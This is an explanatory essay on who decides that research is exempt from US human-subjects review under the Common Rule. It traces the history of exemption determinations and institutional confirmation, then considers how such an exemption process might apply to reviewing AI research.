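# Who decides that AI research is exempt from review: the researcher or the institution?

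## What is an exemption from research review, and who can declare one?

Research review means that someone other than the researcher examines a study for risks, usually before it starts. In the United States, the main review system covers research on people and is based on the Common Rule, a federal regulation first published in 1991, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). The rule requires a committee, the institutional review board (IRB), to approve research on people that federal agencies conduct or support, but it exempts a list of low-risk categories. It does not specify who decides whether a particular study is exempt, and universities have settled this in different ways. Any review system for AI research would also need exemptions and someone to apply them, because most machine learning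 experiments are ordinary and a few are dangerous.

### An anonymous survey

Suppose a sociologist at an American university wants to survey 500 nurses online about how well they sleep after night shifts, without collecting names, email addresses or anything else that would identify them. Does she need a committee's approval? The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) enforces the rule on this for work that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) funds or conducts. Its training lesson, *What Is Human Subjects Research?*, gives three questions to answer in a fixed order.

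The rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", and the survey meets that definition. A ward manager who gave her own staff the same questionnaire to fix the rota probably would not be doing research in this sense, since she only wants to know about one ward. OHRP points out that plenty of published information comes from activities outside the definition, so publication does not settle whether an activity is research. The rule also excludes journalism and oral history, along with certain public health surveillance, criminal justice and national security work.

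A project involves human subjects if the researcher obtains information about living people through some contact or intervention, or handles their identifiable private information. An anonymous survey therefore still involves human subjects. The lesson has a quiz question on a similar case, in which people complete a task on a computer and answer questions while the researcher records no identities, and the answer key classes it as human subjects research. The subjects are the people the information is about, even if someone else provides it. If a researcher asks mothers only about their newborns, only the babies are subjects.

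*Protection of Human Subjects*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), exempts survey research if the researcher records the answers so that nobody can readily tell who gave them. Because the sociologist's survey is anonymous, it is exempt, and federal law does not require an IRB to approve it or check on it later. This exemption would not apply if she surveyed children, because for them it covers only educational tests and observing public behavior without taking part in it.

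### What exempt research escapes

An IRB has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. It can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it. To approve it, the members must find that the study minimizes risks to subjects, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge, that subjects are chosen fairly, and that there are proper arrangements for consent and privacy. Members may not review projects in which they have a conflicting interest.

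Full board review is the most demanding level. A majority of the members must meet, a majority of those present must approve the study, and the board normally reviews it again at least once a year. In expedited review, the chair or one or more experienced members review the study instead. They can do anything the board can except reject a study, which requires full board review. They can review types of studies that HHS has listed, unless they find more than minimal risk, and minor changes to studies already approved. Some exempt categories require limited IRB review, a much narrower check, chiefly of privacy safeguards, that a single IRB member can do. All other exempt research gets no IRB review under the rule.

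Minimal risk means that the harm or discomfort the researcher anticipates is no more likely and no worse than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological tests. The definition sets no numerical threshold, so sensible reviewers can disagree about whether a study meets it. A study is exempt because it fits the description of one of the eight exempt categories, none of which mentions minimal risk. Exemption is therefore easier to decide with a form than risk is, because a question such as "did you record names?" has a definite answer.

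| Category | What it covers | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal teaching practice in educational settings | Unlikely to harm students' learning or the assessment of teachers |
| 2 | Educational tests, surveys, interviews, observation of public behavior | Anonymous records, or answers that would do no damage if disclosed, or limited IRB review |
| 3 | Benign behavioral interventions with adults | Agreement in advance, plus one of the conditions in category 2 |
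| 4 | Reuse of identifiable data or biological samples without consent | A public source, anonymous records, or coverage by certain health privacy or federal data rules |
| 5 | Federal studies of public benefit and service programs | Public listing before the study starts |
| 6 | Taste tests and consumer studies of food | Wholesome food without additives, or ingredients within safe levels |
| 7 | Storage of identifiable data or samples for later research | Broad consent (agreement in advance to future research uses) and limited IRB review |
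| 8 | Later research on identifiable data or samples under broad consent | Limited IRB review, and no plan to return individual results |

Categories 2, 3 and 4 cover most surveys, simple behavioral experiments and reuse of data.

Under category 2, the sociologist could keep the nurses' names if disclosing their answers would not reasonably expose them to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation. Answers about sleep probably meet this condition. If she asked named nurses whether they had ever given a patient the wrong drug while tired, the answers could get someone fired, and the study would be exempt only after a limited IRB review.

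Category 3 covers interventions that are brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to have a significant lasting effect. The rule's examples are playing an online game, solving puzzles under various noise conditions and dividing a small sum of cash with someone else. An experiment in which adults solve puzzles with or without a chatbot's help seems to fit. The researcher may deceive subjects only if they agree beforehand to be misled or kept unaware. The researcher must also have "no reason to think" that subjects will find the intervention offensive or embarrassing, which is much harder for an outsider to check than whether a dataset contains names.

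Category 4 covers research that reuses existing information. If the source is not public, the researcher may look at identifiable records as long as she writes down nothing that identifies anyone, contacts nobody and does not try to re-identify people. UC Irvine's *IRB Review of Human Subjects Research* (2022), a campus policy, counts archives as "publicly available" even if they charge a fee or require visitors to register.

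### Who gets to declare it

The sociologist's survey has the same status under federal law at Ohio State and UC Irvine, but she could not send it out tomorrow at Ohio State, where researchers may not make their own determinations of exemption. She would have to submit a full research plan and wait, typically around three weeks, for the university's research office to confirm that the study was exempt before she collected any data. If she later reworded a question, she would have to file again. At UC Irvine, she could probably confirm the exemption herself with an online tool.

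"Exempt" can mean that no IRB has to approve a study, or that the researcher can start without anyone confirming her reading of the rule. The Common Rule grants the first exemption and leaves institutions to decide on the second. Institutional policies can therefore read oddly. The University of Southern Maine's *HRPP 010 Exempt Determinations* (2022) acknowledges that certain activities are exempt from IRB review, but still requires a review of them under the university's own ethical standards, and refers to research "approved with an exempt review".

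Institutions can choose among several ways to decide whether a study is exempt. One is unaided self-certification, in which the researcher reads the rule, decides that the study is exempt and begins. The regulations do not forbid this, but HHS advises against it in OHRP's answers to common questions about exemption, because the researcher has a conflict of interest.

With an exemption decision tool, a researcher answers fixed questions to determine whether a project is exempt. UC Irvine's tool covers categories 1 to 4 and excludes many projects, including those that involve FDA-regulated research, use of the university's protected health information, targeted recruitment of children or prisoners, international research, or a team member with a disclosable financial interest. A researcher whose project meets any exclusion must apply for confirmation by IRB staff or a chair.

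File-and-begin registration adds a record that can be spot-checked later. In the version HHS describes, the researcher completes a checklist or web form, files it with the institution and starts at once, without waiting for anyone to read it.

At Ohio State, the institution rather than the researcher decides whether a study is exempt, and according to OHRP, most institutions work this way. The person who decides need not sit on the IRB. The University of Southern Maine gives the decision to a compliance administrator or that person's designees, and the University of Virginia gives it to an experienced member of the IRB staff.

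No arrangement gives the researcher complete control. Some exemptions under the rule require limited IRB review, which an IRB has to carry out, so the University of Virginia passes those cases from staff to an IRB member. HHS also has the final say on whether research it conducts or supports is exempt.

Exemption decisions may soon become more common. HHS says in a statement of its regulatory priorities that it is considering changes to the Common Rule, including wider exemptions for certain low-risk research. Its examples of changes do not include naming who would apply the exemptions.

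### Two ways to get it wrong

A wrong exemption occurs when work that needed review goes ahead as exempt. Needless review also happens, when exempt work is reviewed anyway. Young (2019), in *Suggestions for Improving Exempt Determinations by IRBs*, reports the experience of Christine DeLussey, who supervised IRB operations at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Some researchers applied for expedited review of studies that could have been exempt, and others claimed exemption for studies that needed expedited review.

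Needless review takes up the researcher's time, and she knows it, while a wrong exemption removes a protection that subjects usually don't know they were owed. Under self-certification, a wrong exemption may also go unnoticed unless someone later checks. Having the institution decide makes wrong exemptions less likely if its staff know the rule better than researchers do, but staff can also misread a study, and every exempt project has to wait for their decision.

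Error rates for exemption decisions depend heavily on the denominator. Suppose a university has 1,000 projects, of which 950 qualify as exempt and 50 need review. Researchers correctly declare all 950 exempt, but also wrongly declare 10 of the other 50 exempt. About 1% of the declarations are wrong (10 out of 960), but 20% of the projects that needed review did not get it (10 out of 50). The 1% error rate may be good enough for surveys, but the 20% matters more where a single missed project could do great damage.

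### Why machine learning experiments mostly fall outside

Running a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) on a language model, for example, is probably research under the rule. But it has no human subjects, because the model is not a living individual and the researcher learns nothing about anyone who is. The answer to the second question is therefore no, and the study does not need an exemption.

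Public text used to train a model may name living people. Without contact or intervention by the researcher, they become human subjects only if the researcher handles identifiable *private* information, roughly what a person could reasonably expect to stay unobserved or unpublished. Most published text is not private in that sense. If some of it is, category 4 exempts its reuse because it is publicly available.

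Some machine learning research does involve human subjects, such as training a model on identifiable hospital records or testing how people respond to a chatbot. People who rate a model's answers are a borderline case. As in the example of the mothers and newborns, they are subjects if the researcher studies how they differ, but not if she learns only about the answers. The definition also covers research that *generates* identifiable private information, so a model that identifies who wrote supposedly anonymous records could bring a project back under the rule.

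The Common Rule also covers only research that federal agencies conduct, support or otherwise regulate, so a company that funds its own experiments may fall outside it even when they involve human subjects. Many institutions voluntarily apply the rule to all their research. OHRP announced plans to remove the box on its assurance form that lets institutions make this commitment, but Report on Research Compliance's *In First Project, NACHRP—Successor to SACHRP* (2026) says that the office had not followed up on the announcement.

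Experiments without human subjects can still be unsafe. If a team trains a model to find and exploit software flaws, and the model leaks or attacks a real network during a test, it could harm people who took no part in the study. An IRB would be badly placed to deal with this even if someone sent it the project, because its approval criteria concern risks to subjects. Under the eCFR text, an IRB also should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy, among the research risks it weighs. The duty to report unanticipated problems involving risks "to subjects or others" does cover outsiders, but it applies only after something has gone wrong.

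An AI research review would therefore have to consider outsiders first. Biology already has reviews of this sort. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) describes a US policy, dated July 20, 2026, on research that could make biological agents more dangerous. Institutions with federal life sciences funding must evaluate all their proposed and ongoing life sciences research against the policy's criteria, including projects that nobody suspects of meeting them. The evaluation may find that a project is ordinary, but no project can skip it. The Common Rule supplies little of whatever review AI experiments get today.

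### What carries over to AI

The procedure carries over fairly well to AI research. A review could use ordered questions, categories that depend on checkable facts, a few disqualifying questions, and a record of who declared what. It could also repeat the questions when a study changes. The conflict of interest is the same too, since machine learning researchers want to get on with their work as much as sociologists do.

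The criteria that exempt surveys from review do not suit AI experiments that could harm outsiders. Anonymous records protect a nurse who answers a survey, but they do not help someone whose computer is hacked during an experiment. Outsiders also cannot consent or withdraw, as the nurse can by closing the questionnaire, because they do not know that the experiment exists.

Minimal risk fails because it measures the risk to each person rather than the total expected harm. Suppose an experiment carries a one in a million chance of serious harm to each of 100 million people. Each person's risk could easily pass as a risk of daily life, yet the expected number of people harmed is 100. In a survey, the number of subjects roughly limits the damage from a wrong exemption. An AI experiment may have no such limit, so a rate of wrong exemptions that is tolerable for surveys could be far too high for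 AI.

Researchers also differ in how much they know about their study when they fill in the form. Ohio State describes exempt research as usually performed "as written", with no plan to change the design or the questions. The sociologist has read every question before the first nurse sees it. Someone training a new model can state what she intends to do, but part of the risk depends on the model's capabilities, which she may not know until she has trained it.

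## Why do many US universities insist on confirming exemptions themselves?

No federal rule requires universities to confirm exemptions themselves. In 1981 HHS rejected even a proposal that researchers file their reasons for claiming an exemption. In 1995 its research protection office advised universities not to let researchers decide alone, and many universities then prohibited it. They had their own reasons to do so, since regulators could cite a university for research that skipped a required review, but not for reviewing an exempt survey.

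### What HHS decided in 1981

When HHS (1981) introduced the federal list of exempt categories in January 1981, it predicted that the exemptions would significantly reduce IRBs' workload and scientists' paperwork. It also expected that universities would recruit IRB members more easily and that IRBs would concentrate on the projects that most deserved their attention. Much of this saving disappears if researchers must still send every exempt study to the IRB's office for confirmation.

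In its draft of August 1979, HHS had asked for comments on a requirement that researchers, who would still judge for themselves whether their studies were exempt, file a written justification. Nearly forty people responded, and they split evenly. Supporters thought the filing would further protect subjects. Opponents replied that IRBs would give each justification the equivalent of an expedited review, which would undermine the exemptions without necessarily protecting anyone. Some pointed out that HHS would check claimed exemptions anyway when it assessed grant applications, and others thought the requirement showed an unwarranted distrust of researchers. HHS agreed with the opponents and dropped the requirement.

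The department's lawyers had already reached a similar view. In *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research*, the historian Zachary Schrag (2009) quotes a March 1979 memo in which they explained that, under their proposal, a researcher could conclude that her work was exempt without anyone else's approval. They had weighed the possibility of abuse against the burden of another review, which might closely resemble the one the exemptions were meant to remove. HHS never published this explanation, and Schrag thinks the omission left the regulations ambiguous.

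In 1981, HHS said that institutions "remain free to adopt any administrative procedures relative to exempt categories of research". A university can therefore confirm every exemption itself without breaking the rule, though HHS did not ask universities to do so.

Under the 1981 arrangement, HHS relied on grant applications to check exemption claims, which was enough as long as the rule covered only research that HHS conducted or funded. The lack of a check on other research probably mattered later. Within months, Charles McCarthy, the official who had steered the rule through the department, announced that his office would distribute model agreements encouraging universities to apply federal standards to unfunded research too. By 1985 E. L. Pattullo, a prominent critic of the regulations, estimated that most universities had signed one. These universities had to apply the exemptions to studies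 that no grant reviewer would see, and the campus IRB office was the obvious place to check the exemption claims.

### The change of 1995

During the 1980s universities set their own policies on who could declare research exempt. According to Schrag, some IRB chairs began telling researchers that they could not declare their own work exempt. Richard Louttit of the National Science Foundation, who had helped draft the 1981 rule, called such policies "contradictory" in 1983. He advised that the lead researcher and an institutional official were enough to judge whether a grant proposal was exempt. In 1988 the assistant secretary for health suggested that three arrangements then in use all complied with the regulations: the decision could fall to the researcher, the official who signed the federal form, or the IRB chair.

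Meanwhile the exemptions became harder to apply. Under the 1981 rule, a survey lost its exemption only if the answers were identifiable, could expose people to legal or financial harm, *and* concerned sensitive behavior such as drug use or illegal conduct. The 1991 version dropped the condition about sensitive behavior and added damage to reputation to the list of harms. For example, a survey asking named employees what they think of their managers could get someone fired, but it does not concern sensitive behavior. It was therefore exempt under the 1981 rule, but probably not after 1991. One commenter objected that "reputation" was subjective and hard to define. A vaguer rule gives a university more reason to have someone other than the researcher check the exemption, although the government did not give this reason when it changed its advice.

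Gary Ellis, who directed the Office for Protection from Research Risks (OPRR), OHRP's predecessor, gave the new advice in a letter to institutional officials and IRB chairs on May 5, 1995. He asked institutions to have a clear policy on who decides what is exempt, and to choose people who knew the regulations well. He advised that investigators "should not have the authority to make an independent determination" of exemption, and that institutions should caution them to check with the IRB or another designated authority. Institutions could also review all exempt research, even by the expedited procedure, because this would exceed the federal minimum. HHS still posts the letter and notes that the letter's guidance on exempt research remains in effect.

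Ellis did not explain why researchers should not decide. Schrag writes that OPRR's staff had a sense that some institutions were misreading the exemptions, but that they presented no evidence that this was common, did not ask for public comment, and did not investigate how the change would affect social science. *Regulation of Research on Human Subjects* (2012), by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), instead links the advice to public anger over newspaper reports in 1993 about government-sponsored radiation experiments on people during and after the Second World War. Both explanations may be partly right, but under either one, OPRR changed its position without publishing any finding that researchers were misclassifying their own studies. The radiation experiments would also be a weak reason to distrust researchers who run surveys, since no exemption covers irradiating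 people.

### What OHRP advises now

An archived copy of OHRP's *Exempt Research Determination Frequently Asked Questions*, apparently from March 2011, has the same wording as the page HHS posts today. OHRP's answer to whether someone other than the researcher must review a study before it counts as exempt begins with "No". OHRP says the regulations do require accurate determinations, so that an IRB reviews research that is not exempt. A university could therefore let researchers certify their own studies if they classified them correctly, but confirming every exemption would not guarantee compliance, because its staff could also get one wrong.

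OHRP then repeats the 1995 recommendation and adds the reason Ellis left out, the researcher's potential conflict of interest. It also mentions that researchers may lack detailed knowledge of the regulations. These problems call for different remedies. A sociologist in a hurry might knowingly overstate how anonymous her records are, and a neutral decision-maker would help with that. She might also honestly believe they are anonymous because she has replaced each name with a code number, even though a list in her desk links the codes to the names. A form with a question about such a list would correct this mistake without anyone else's involvement.

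The same answer allows file-and-begin registration, which seems to contradict the recommendation because nobody else looks at the study before it starts. The two are probably consistent because the recommendation concerns only "independent" determinations, in which the researcher interprets the rule herself. If the university writes yes-or-no questions whose answers determine whether a study is exempt, it has already interpreted the rule, and the researcher only supplies the facts. OHRP's main condition is that the procedure must lead to correct determinations. It recommends recording the exemption category so that auditors can check it, but it sets no acceptable error rate.

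While rewriting the Common Rule between 2011 and 2017, HHS at one point proposed a federal tool for deciding exemptions. The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), still does not specify who decides.

### How a recommendation became a ban

Some training material gets this right. In a guide for the research ethics training provider CITI Program, Lorna Hicks of Duke University explains that neither the old rule nor the new one restricts who can decide whether research is exempt, and that OHRP only recommends against leaving the decision to investigators.

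Other guidance is less careful. NYU Wagner's *What is Exempt*, a page for social scientists at New York University's school of public service, states that the determination "cannot be done by the investigator" and cites the 1995 letter as the authority, although Ellis had only advised against letting investigators decide. NYU Wagner also blames institutional confirmation for much of the trouble that social scientists have with IRBs, so even critics of the practice came to believe that federal policy required it.

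Local policies often omit the source of the ban on researchers exempting their own work. According to Michigan State University's *Exempt Review*, "the investigator may not make the determination of exempt status", and research cannot begin until a determination letter arrives. The University of Maine's *IRB Exemption Categories* has a similar statement. Both universities are entitled to make this rule, but a researcher who reads it beneath a list of federal categories will probably assume that it is federal too.

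The University of Oregon is more open about its reasons. Its *Exempt Review Changes* cites OHRP's recommendation and says the university will therefore continue to issue determinations "at this time". However, its summary omits the word "independent" and does not mention that OHRP would accept a checklist that lets researchers start immediately. Oregon's researchers do complete a self-assessment tool, which is half of what OHRP describes, but they must then submit an application so that staff can verify the result.

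The clearest case is the Veterans Health Administration's *Guidance on Exempt Research Determination* (2014), which is evidently based on OHRP's text. It repeats almost word for word OHRP's suggestion of a checklist of yes-or-no questions. OHRP's next sentence lets the researcher begin at once, but the guidance instead requires that the study materials corroborate the researcher's answers. OHRP only recommends that institutions not give investigators the authority to make exemption determinations, while the guidance states that they "do not have the authority" and must submit the study to the IRB.

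Confirmation also tends to bring further obligations with it, as these three policies show.

| Institution | Who confirms the exemption | What the researcher may still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan State University | IRB staff, the chair or members | Make a new submission if outside funding arrives, with limited exceptions |
| University of Oregon | Compliance staff | Submit amendments, and close or extend the study before its confirmation expires |
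| Veterans Health Administration | Usually the IRB chair or an experienced member, sometimes trained staff | File an amendment before any change, and undergo yearly review by a separate research committee |

Michigan State may want to check whether a funder has its own rules, but requiring researchers to resubmit an exempt study because of a grant is odd, since the grant does not change what happens to the subjects. An exempt study at a veterans' hospital gets a committee review every year, about as often as the Common Rule normally requires for research that needed full board approval.

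Some institutions have gone further and changed what exemption means. Methodist University's *Exempt from Continuing Institutional Review Board* uses the term to mean exemption only from *continuing* review, so the IRB still has to certify the project first. The University of Rochester's *Guideline for Exempt Status Determination* (2019) lets the board deny an exemption whenever it is concerned for the subjects' welfare. This may well protect some people, but the decision then depends on the board's judgment about risk rather than on whether the study fits a category, so the researcher can no longer work out the answer by reading the federal rule.

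### Why universities chose the stricter version

When research goes ahead without a required review, the federal government holds the institution responsible. HHS publishes a list of the kinds of noncompliance that OHRP has found, with links to letters that name the institutions. The list includes letters about nonexempt research conducted without IRB review or approval, sent to Boston University Medical Center in 2013, East Tennessee State University (twice) in 2014, the University of Texas at San Antonio in 2016 and Bloomsburg University in 2020.

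Five letters in about seven years is not many for a whole country, and the list does not show how many of these cases began with a researcher who wrongly thought her study was exempt. In one case, Howard University in 2015, the institution itself misapplied exemptions, so taking the decision away from researchers would not have prevented the mistake. Among other errors, Howard applied an exemption that then covered only existing data to data that did not yet exist.

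The fear was probably greater around 2000, when federal officials halted research at some institutions. *Mission Creep*, a trade article on a University of Illinois report about IRBs, quotes one of the people behind that report, who recalled "universities running scared because the feds were shutting down places". The remark does not show that any shutdown involved a wrong exemption. But an administrator who had watched officials halt research at another university would have tightened her own procedures without waiting for a case about surveys.

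Universities face no comparable pressure to avoid needless review. The 2009 version of the federal list (OHRP, 2009) contains 51 kinds of noncompliance. Three are for applying exemptions too generously, and none is for needless review. The closest is an overburdened IRB, which needless review could contribute to.

Suppose a university receives 1,000 exemption claims a year, of which 10 are wrong. Its review office catches 8 of the 10, and each study waits two weeks for an answer. The office can point to the 8 wrong exemptions it prevented. The 990 studies that really were exempt wait a combined 1,980 weeks, but this delay falls on the researchers, and few of them lose enough time to make a fight worthwhile. The delay may still be justified if the 8 studies would have done serious harm. But the office has a reason to check claims either way, because regulators can cite the university for skipping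 a required review even if nobody is hurt.

Susan Rose, who directed the University of Southern California's office for the protection of research subjects, says in another article titled *Mission Creep* that "people have overreacted out of fear of missing something".

According to the AAUP, an institution with federal funding had to promise that all its non-exempt research on people would meet certain ethical standards, whoever paid for it. It could have designed a separate system for research without federal money, but most institutions sent all non-exempt research to the IRB because they feared lawsuits from subjects and did not want to endanger their federal funds. If a university had also checked the box on its assurance form that extends the Common Rule to all its research, a wrong exemption for a privately funded survey could break a commitment to the federal government. None of this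 obliged a university to review exempt research, but it made the boundary between exempt and non-exempt research matter for every study on campus, which gave the IRB office a reason to check exemptions itself.

### What confirmation costs

HHS expected the 1981 exemptions to save a great deal of work, but it is hard to say how much they saved or how much of that saving was lost to confirming exemptions. McCarthy claimed at the time that the new rule would deregulate about 80% of research. Schrag found no trace of any investigation that could have produced this figure and concludes that McCarthy almost certainly invented it. Schrag also describes a resurgence of IRB activity after 1995, when scholars who had trained in the quieter years were astonished to learn that their work was now subject to review. His evidence is these scholars' testimony, which doesn't show how many exempt studies were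 submitted.

HHS later doubted that the practice was worthwhile. In its 2011 notice, which the AAUP quotes, it wrote that its own 1995 recommendation "appears to slow research without adding significant protection to subjects". The word "appears" suggests that this was an impression rather than a measurement.

Figures specific to exempt submissions are hard to find. Ohio State's typical wait of around three weeks may not be representative of other universities. Estimating the burden of confirming exemptions would require data on how many exempt submissions universities receive, what share of the IRB caseload they make up, how long researchers wait, and how many hours staff and researchers spend on each one. Figures for IRB review as a whole would probably exaggerate that burden, because they include full board reviews, which have longer applications and must wait for a meeting.

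Even good data on waiting times would miss some of the burdens of review. A three-week wait may matter little to a professor who is still hiring an assistant, but it takes up a fifth of a 15-week semester for a student with a term project. Some students will choose a project that does not involve people instead. Researchers who must file again to change a question may keep a badly worded one, and no office records this.

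NYU Wagner also describes how a brief check to confirm an exemption leads to requests for more information, then to an exhaustive review, and finally to the application of every element of the regulations, "just to be safe". It offers this as an opinion and doesn't say how often it happens. If it is common, confirmation often takes much more work than reading a short form.

### The case against confirmation

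The AAUP wants researchers to decide whether their own work is exempt. It says that withdrawing the 1995 recommendation, which in its view turned exempt research into non-exempt research, would improve the IRB system more than any other single change. It points out that researchers made relatively few complaints about academic freedom between 1981 and 1995, and many more afterwards. Schrag adds that the looser rules of the 1980s did not lead to a flood of unethical research, or at least not one that regulators cited when they tightened the rules. This is some evidence, though weak, that self-certification did little harm.

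 Subjects rarely learn of a wrong exemption, and some universities were already confirming exemptions in those years.

The AAUP also argues that IRBs are no better than researchers at deciding the hard cases. It would exempt research on autonomous adults that either poses no more than minimal risk or consists entirely of speech or writing that both sides engage in freely. It expects people to agree about most studies under the minimal-risk test and to dispute the borderline ones. In those cases, either the question has no answer, because nobody can say exactly how low a very low risk is, or nobody yet has the evidence to settle it.

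This argument applies better to the AAUP's proposed test than to the existing exemptions. The law determines whether a survey of children can be exempt, and an administrator who handles such cases every week is more likely to know the rule than a sociologist who has never surveyed children. Even in a borderline case, some people would prefer the decision to come from someone who gains nothing from the research starting quickly.

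The AAUP is more convincing on deliberate misuse. A researcher who would lie about an exemption could also get a study approved and then carry it out improperly, and the university can bring misconduct charges in both cases. It can also charge a researcher who did not know that her study was too risky but should have known. Confirmation offers limited protection against liars, since staff mostly see what the researcher chooses to tell them. For honest mistakes, the AAUP suggests that universities appoint an adviser for researchers who are new or unsure, and that departments keep records of their members' research and its impact on subjects. It accepts that some mistakes would remain, but considers them a lesser evil than reviewing everything.

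The AAUP also argues that researchers should not need permission to ask people how they plan to vote, because nobody needs permission from a "Moral Review Board" to ask a neighbor the same question. If this is right, confirmation would be objectionable even if it took five minutes and were always accurate. People who think universities may set conditions on work done in their name will not be persuaded, and no data on exemptions would settle the disagreement.

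The AAUP is also an interested party, since it represents researchers who have to wait for confirmation. It read 28 of the more than 1,100 responses to the government's 2011 notice to learn what troubled researchers. Those 28 came mostly from scholarly associations in fields that had complained about the rules, and many objected to needing approval for an exemption. They show what the critics dislike, but not how many researchers agree with them.

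The Illinois White Paper, a University of Illinois report, focuses more on waste. A committee led by C. K. Gunsalus, a research ethics specialist at the university, used the term "mission creep" for the spread of IRB review into work that did not need it. The University of Illinois News Bureau reported that universities encouraged this spread to avoid scandals and lawsuits, and quoted Gunsalus as saying that the process spends too much time on "form over substance". In the American Historical Association's (2006) summary of the argument, IRBs that spend their energy on low-risk research have less left for the risky research that needs oversight. HHS had made the same point in favor of exemptions in 1981.

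The strength of this argument depends on who confirms exemptions. If a junior administrator handles them and the board never sees them, the board loses little time, although the office may have less time to prepare risky cases. If board members do the work, it takes their time directly. At the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, the White Paper's own university, a designated IRB member reviews every exemption request and makes the final determination, according to *OPRS SOP 402*.

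The White Paper recommended gathering more data about what IRBs do, which suggests that it lacked enough data to prove its case. It also recommended removing journalism and oral history from IRB oversight, and the Common Rule has since excluded both. Five years later, in *Combating 'mission creep' in IRB review*, Gunsalus said that discussion of the wider problem had moved forward but solutions remained elusive.

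### The case for confirmation

A letter from the university can be useful to the researcher. Journals and funders may want evidence that a study was exempt, and she may not want to rely on her own word, though it is unclear how often they insist on a letter from someone else. Other offices on campus use the records too. Michigan State University doesn't require researchers to report staff changes on exempt studies, but it lets them do so, partly so that the IRB office can pass the information to the Graduate School. These are good reasons to keep a record, but weaker reasons to make researchers wait for one, because a web form could issue a dated receipt as soon as a researcher submits it.

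A second reader may also improve a study that really is exempt. Exemption removes the Common Rule's consent requirements, but HHS noted in 1981 that it does not affect other laws. Many professional codes also still require researchers to obtain consent. A staff member might notice that the sociologist's questionnaire never says who is running the survey, or that she plans to keep identifiable answers on a shared laptop. This benefit is plausible, but none of the university policies above cites the evidence needed to show it, a comparison of similar studies with and without confirmation. The voluntary adviser the AAUP suggests would give some of the same help, although researchers who see no problem with their study are unlikely to ask.

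The best argument for confirmation is that researchers misread the categories, as DeLussey saw in Philadelphia. Most of them have little reason to learn rules that they use once a year. Staff who apply the rules every week should do better, though Howard University's case shows that institutions also make mistakes. But a university could instead give researchers a well-designed checklist, which OHRP would also accept. Confirmation is worth the wait only if staff catch enough wrong exemptions that such a checklist would miss.

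## Why did the US government propose an exemption decision tool and then drop it?

HHS tried twice in the 2010s to let researchers begin exempt studies without waiting for someone to confirm the exemption. In 2011 it suggested that they file a one-page form and start work. In 2015 it suggested that they answer questions in a federal web tool, which would determine whether the study was exempt. But HHS had not built the tool when it asked for comments, and most commenters on the idea said they could not judge a tool they had not seen. HHS dropped the proposal in 2017, and universities could keep confirming every exemption themselves.

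### The "excused" category of 2011

In July 2011 HHS published an advance notice, which an agency uses to present ideas before it drafts a rule. One idea was to replace the "exempt" category of research with "excused". Excused studies still wouldn't need IRB review, but they would have to meet new federal standards for data security, and some would need the subjects' consent, so "exempt" no longer seemed accurate. HHS admitted that "excused" might not be ideal either, and asked whether people would prefer "registered".

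The new category would have been much wider than the exemptions of the time. Surveys and interviews with competent adults would have qualified on any topic, even if the researcher kept names. HHS reasoned that the main danger in such studies is leaked information. It doubted that IRB members were experts in preventing leaks and thought standard data protections might work better. The sociologist who asks named nurses about their drug errors would have been excused, as long as she stored the answers securely.

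To register a study, the researcher would file a form of about one page saying who was in charge and what the study was for. The researcher could then begin. The institution could read some of the forms as they arrived and send a study for expedited review or, very rarely, to the full board. HHS expected institutions to do this with only a small percentage of studies. It wanted to discourage them from reviewing every form in detail, before or after the work began.

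Institutions would instead audit a random sample of excused studies afterwards. In most cases the auditor would only read the registration form, much as staff already did when they confirmed an exemption. HHS hoped that some evidence of how well researchers were classifying their work would make it easier for universities to let them go ahead.

A small audit can easily miss rare mistakes, though. Suppose a university registers 1,000 studies a year, 10 of which needed review, and audits 50 at random. The audit has about a 60% chance of finding none of the 10. Combined results from many universities could have shown how often researchers get exemptions wrong.

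HHS had its own doubts. It asked whether researchers had the objectivity and expertise to classify their work, whether a one-page form would contain enough information for an audit, and whether researchers should wait a week before starting so that the institution could look at the form. It also asked whether the audits would create more work than the existing system.

Commenters wanted to know more about what registration would involve, though they did not necessarily oppose it. Several institutions that already confirmed exemptions thought it would only add paperwork. Researchers who did exempt work strongly opposed it as a new burden. It would have been an extra chore at a university that already let researchers decide alone, but at Ohio State a short form and an immediate start would have replaced a wait of about three weeks. COGR, an association of research universities, asked HHS to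 improve the exempt categories without creating an "excused" category.

Relias Media's *Proposed Common Rule changes have pros and cons for institutions*, a trade article about the 2011 notice, quotes a commentator, Goebel, who worried that federal auditors might later fault a university for holding forms that nobody had reviewed. He also asked how a university could make researchers file a form that nobody looked at. He proposed that IRB staff read each form and agree in writing that the study was exempt, which means the institution would still make the determination.

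### The tool HHS proposed in 2015

In September 2015 HHS and fifteen other departments and agencies published a formal proposal that dropped the registration scheme. According to HHS's later summary in the Federal Register, the proposal would have allowed only two ways of deciding that a study was exempt. Someone could run the study through a federal decision tool, or a person who knew the exemption categories and had enough information about the study could decide. Researchers generally could not decide about their own studies without the tool, because they had a conflict of interest.

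HHS planned to build a web-based tool, and other agencies could adopt it or create their own. According to *Unpacking the NPRM* (2015), a blog post by Hurley and Avrakotos for an association of research ethics professionals, the tool would return one of three rulings: exempt, not exempt, or in need of an experienced reviewer. Because the tool could refer hard cases to a reviewer, its designers would not have to write a rule for each one.

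The proposal also included a safe harbor. If the answers entered into the tool were accurate, federal agencies would presume that its result was correct. Universities had taken the decision away from researchers because they feared liability. HHS thought the safe harbor would remove that concern, and expected researchers to use the tool themselves in many cases.

The safe harbor would in effect have covered mistakes in the tool but not mistakes in the answers. If HHS had worded a question badly and the tool had wrongly exempted a survey of 15-year-olds, the university would have been protected as long as the researcher had answered accurately. But suppose a researcher surveying adults about drug use said the records were anonymous because she forgot that her survey software stores email addresses. The university would have lost its protection even though she hadn't lied. Honest mistakes like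 this are probably more common than lies, so universities would still have taken some risk by letting researchers use the tool.

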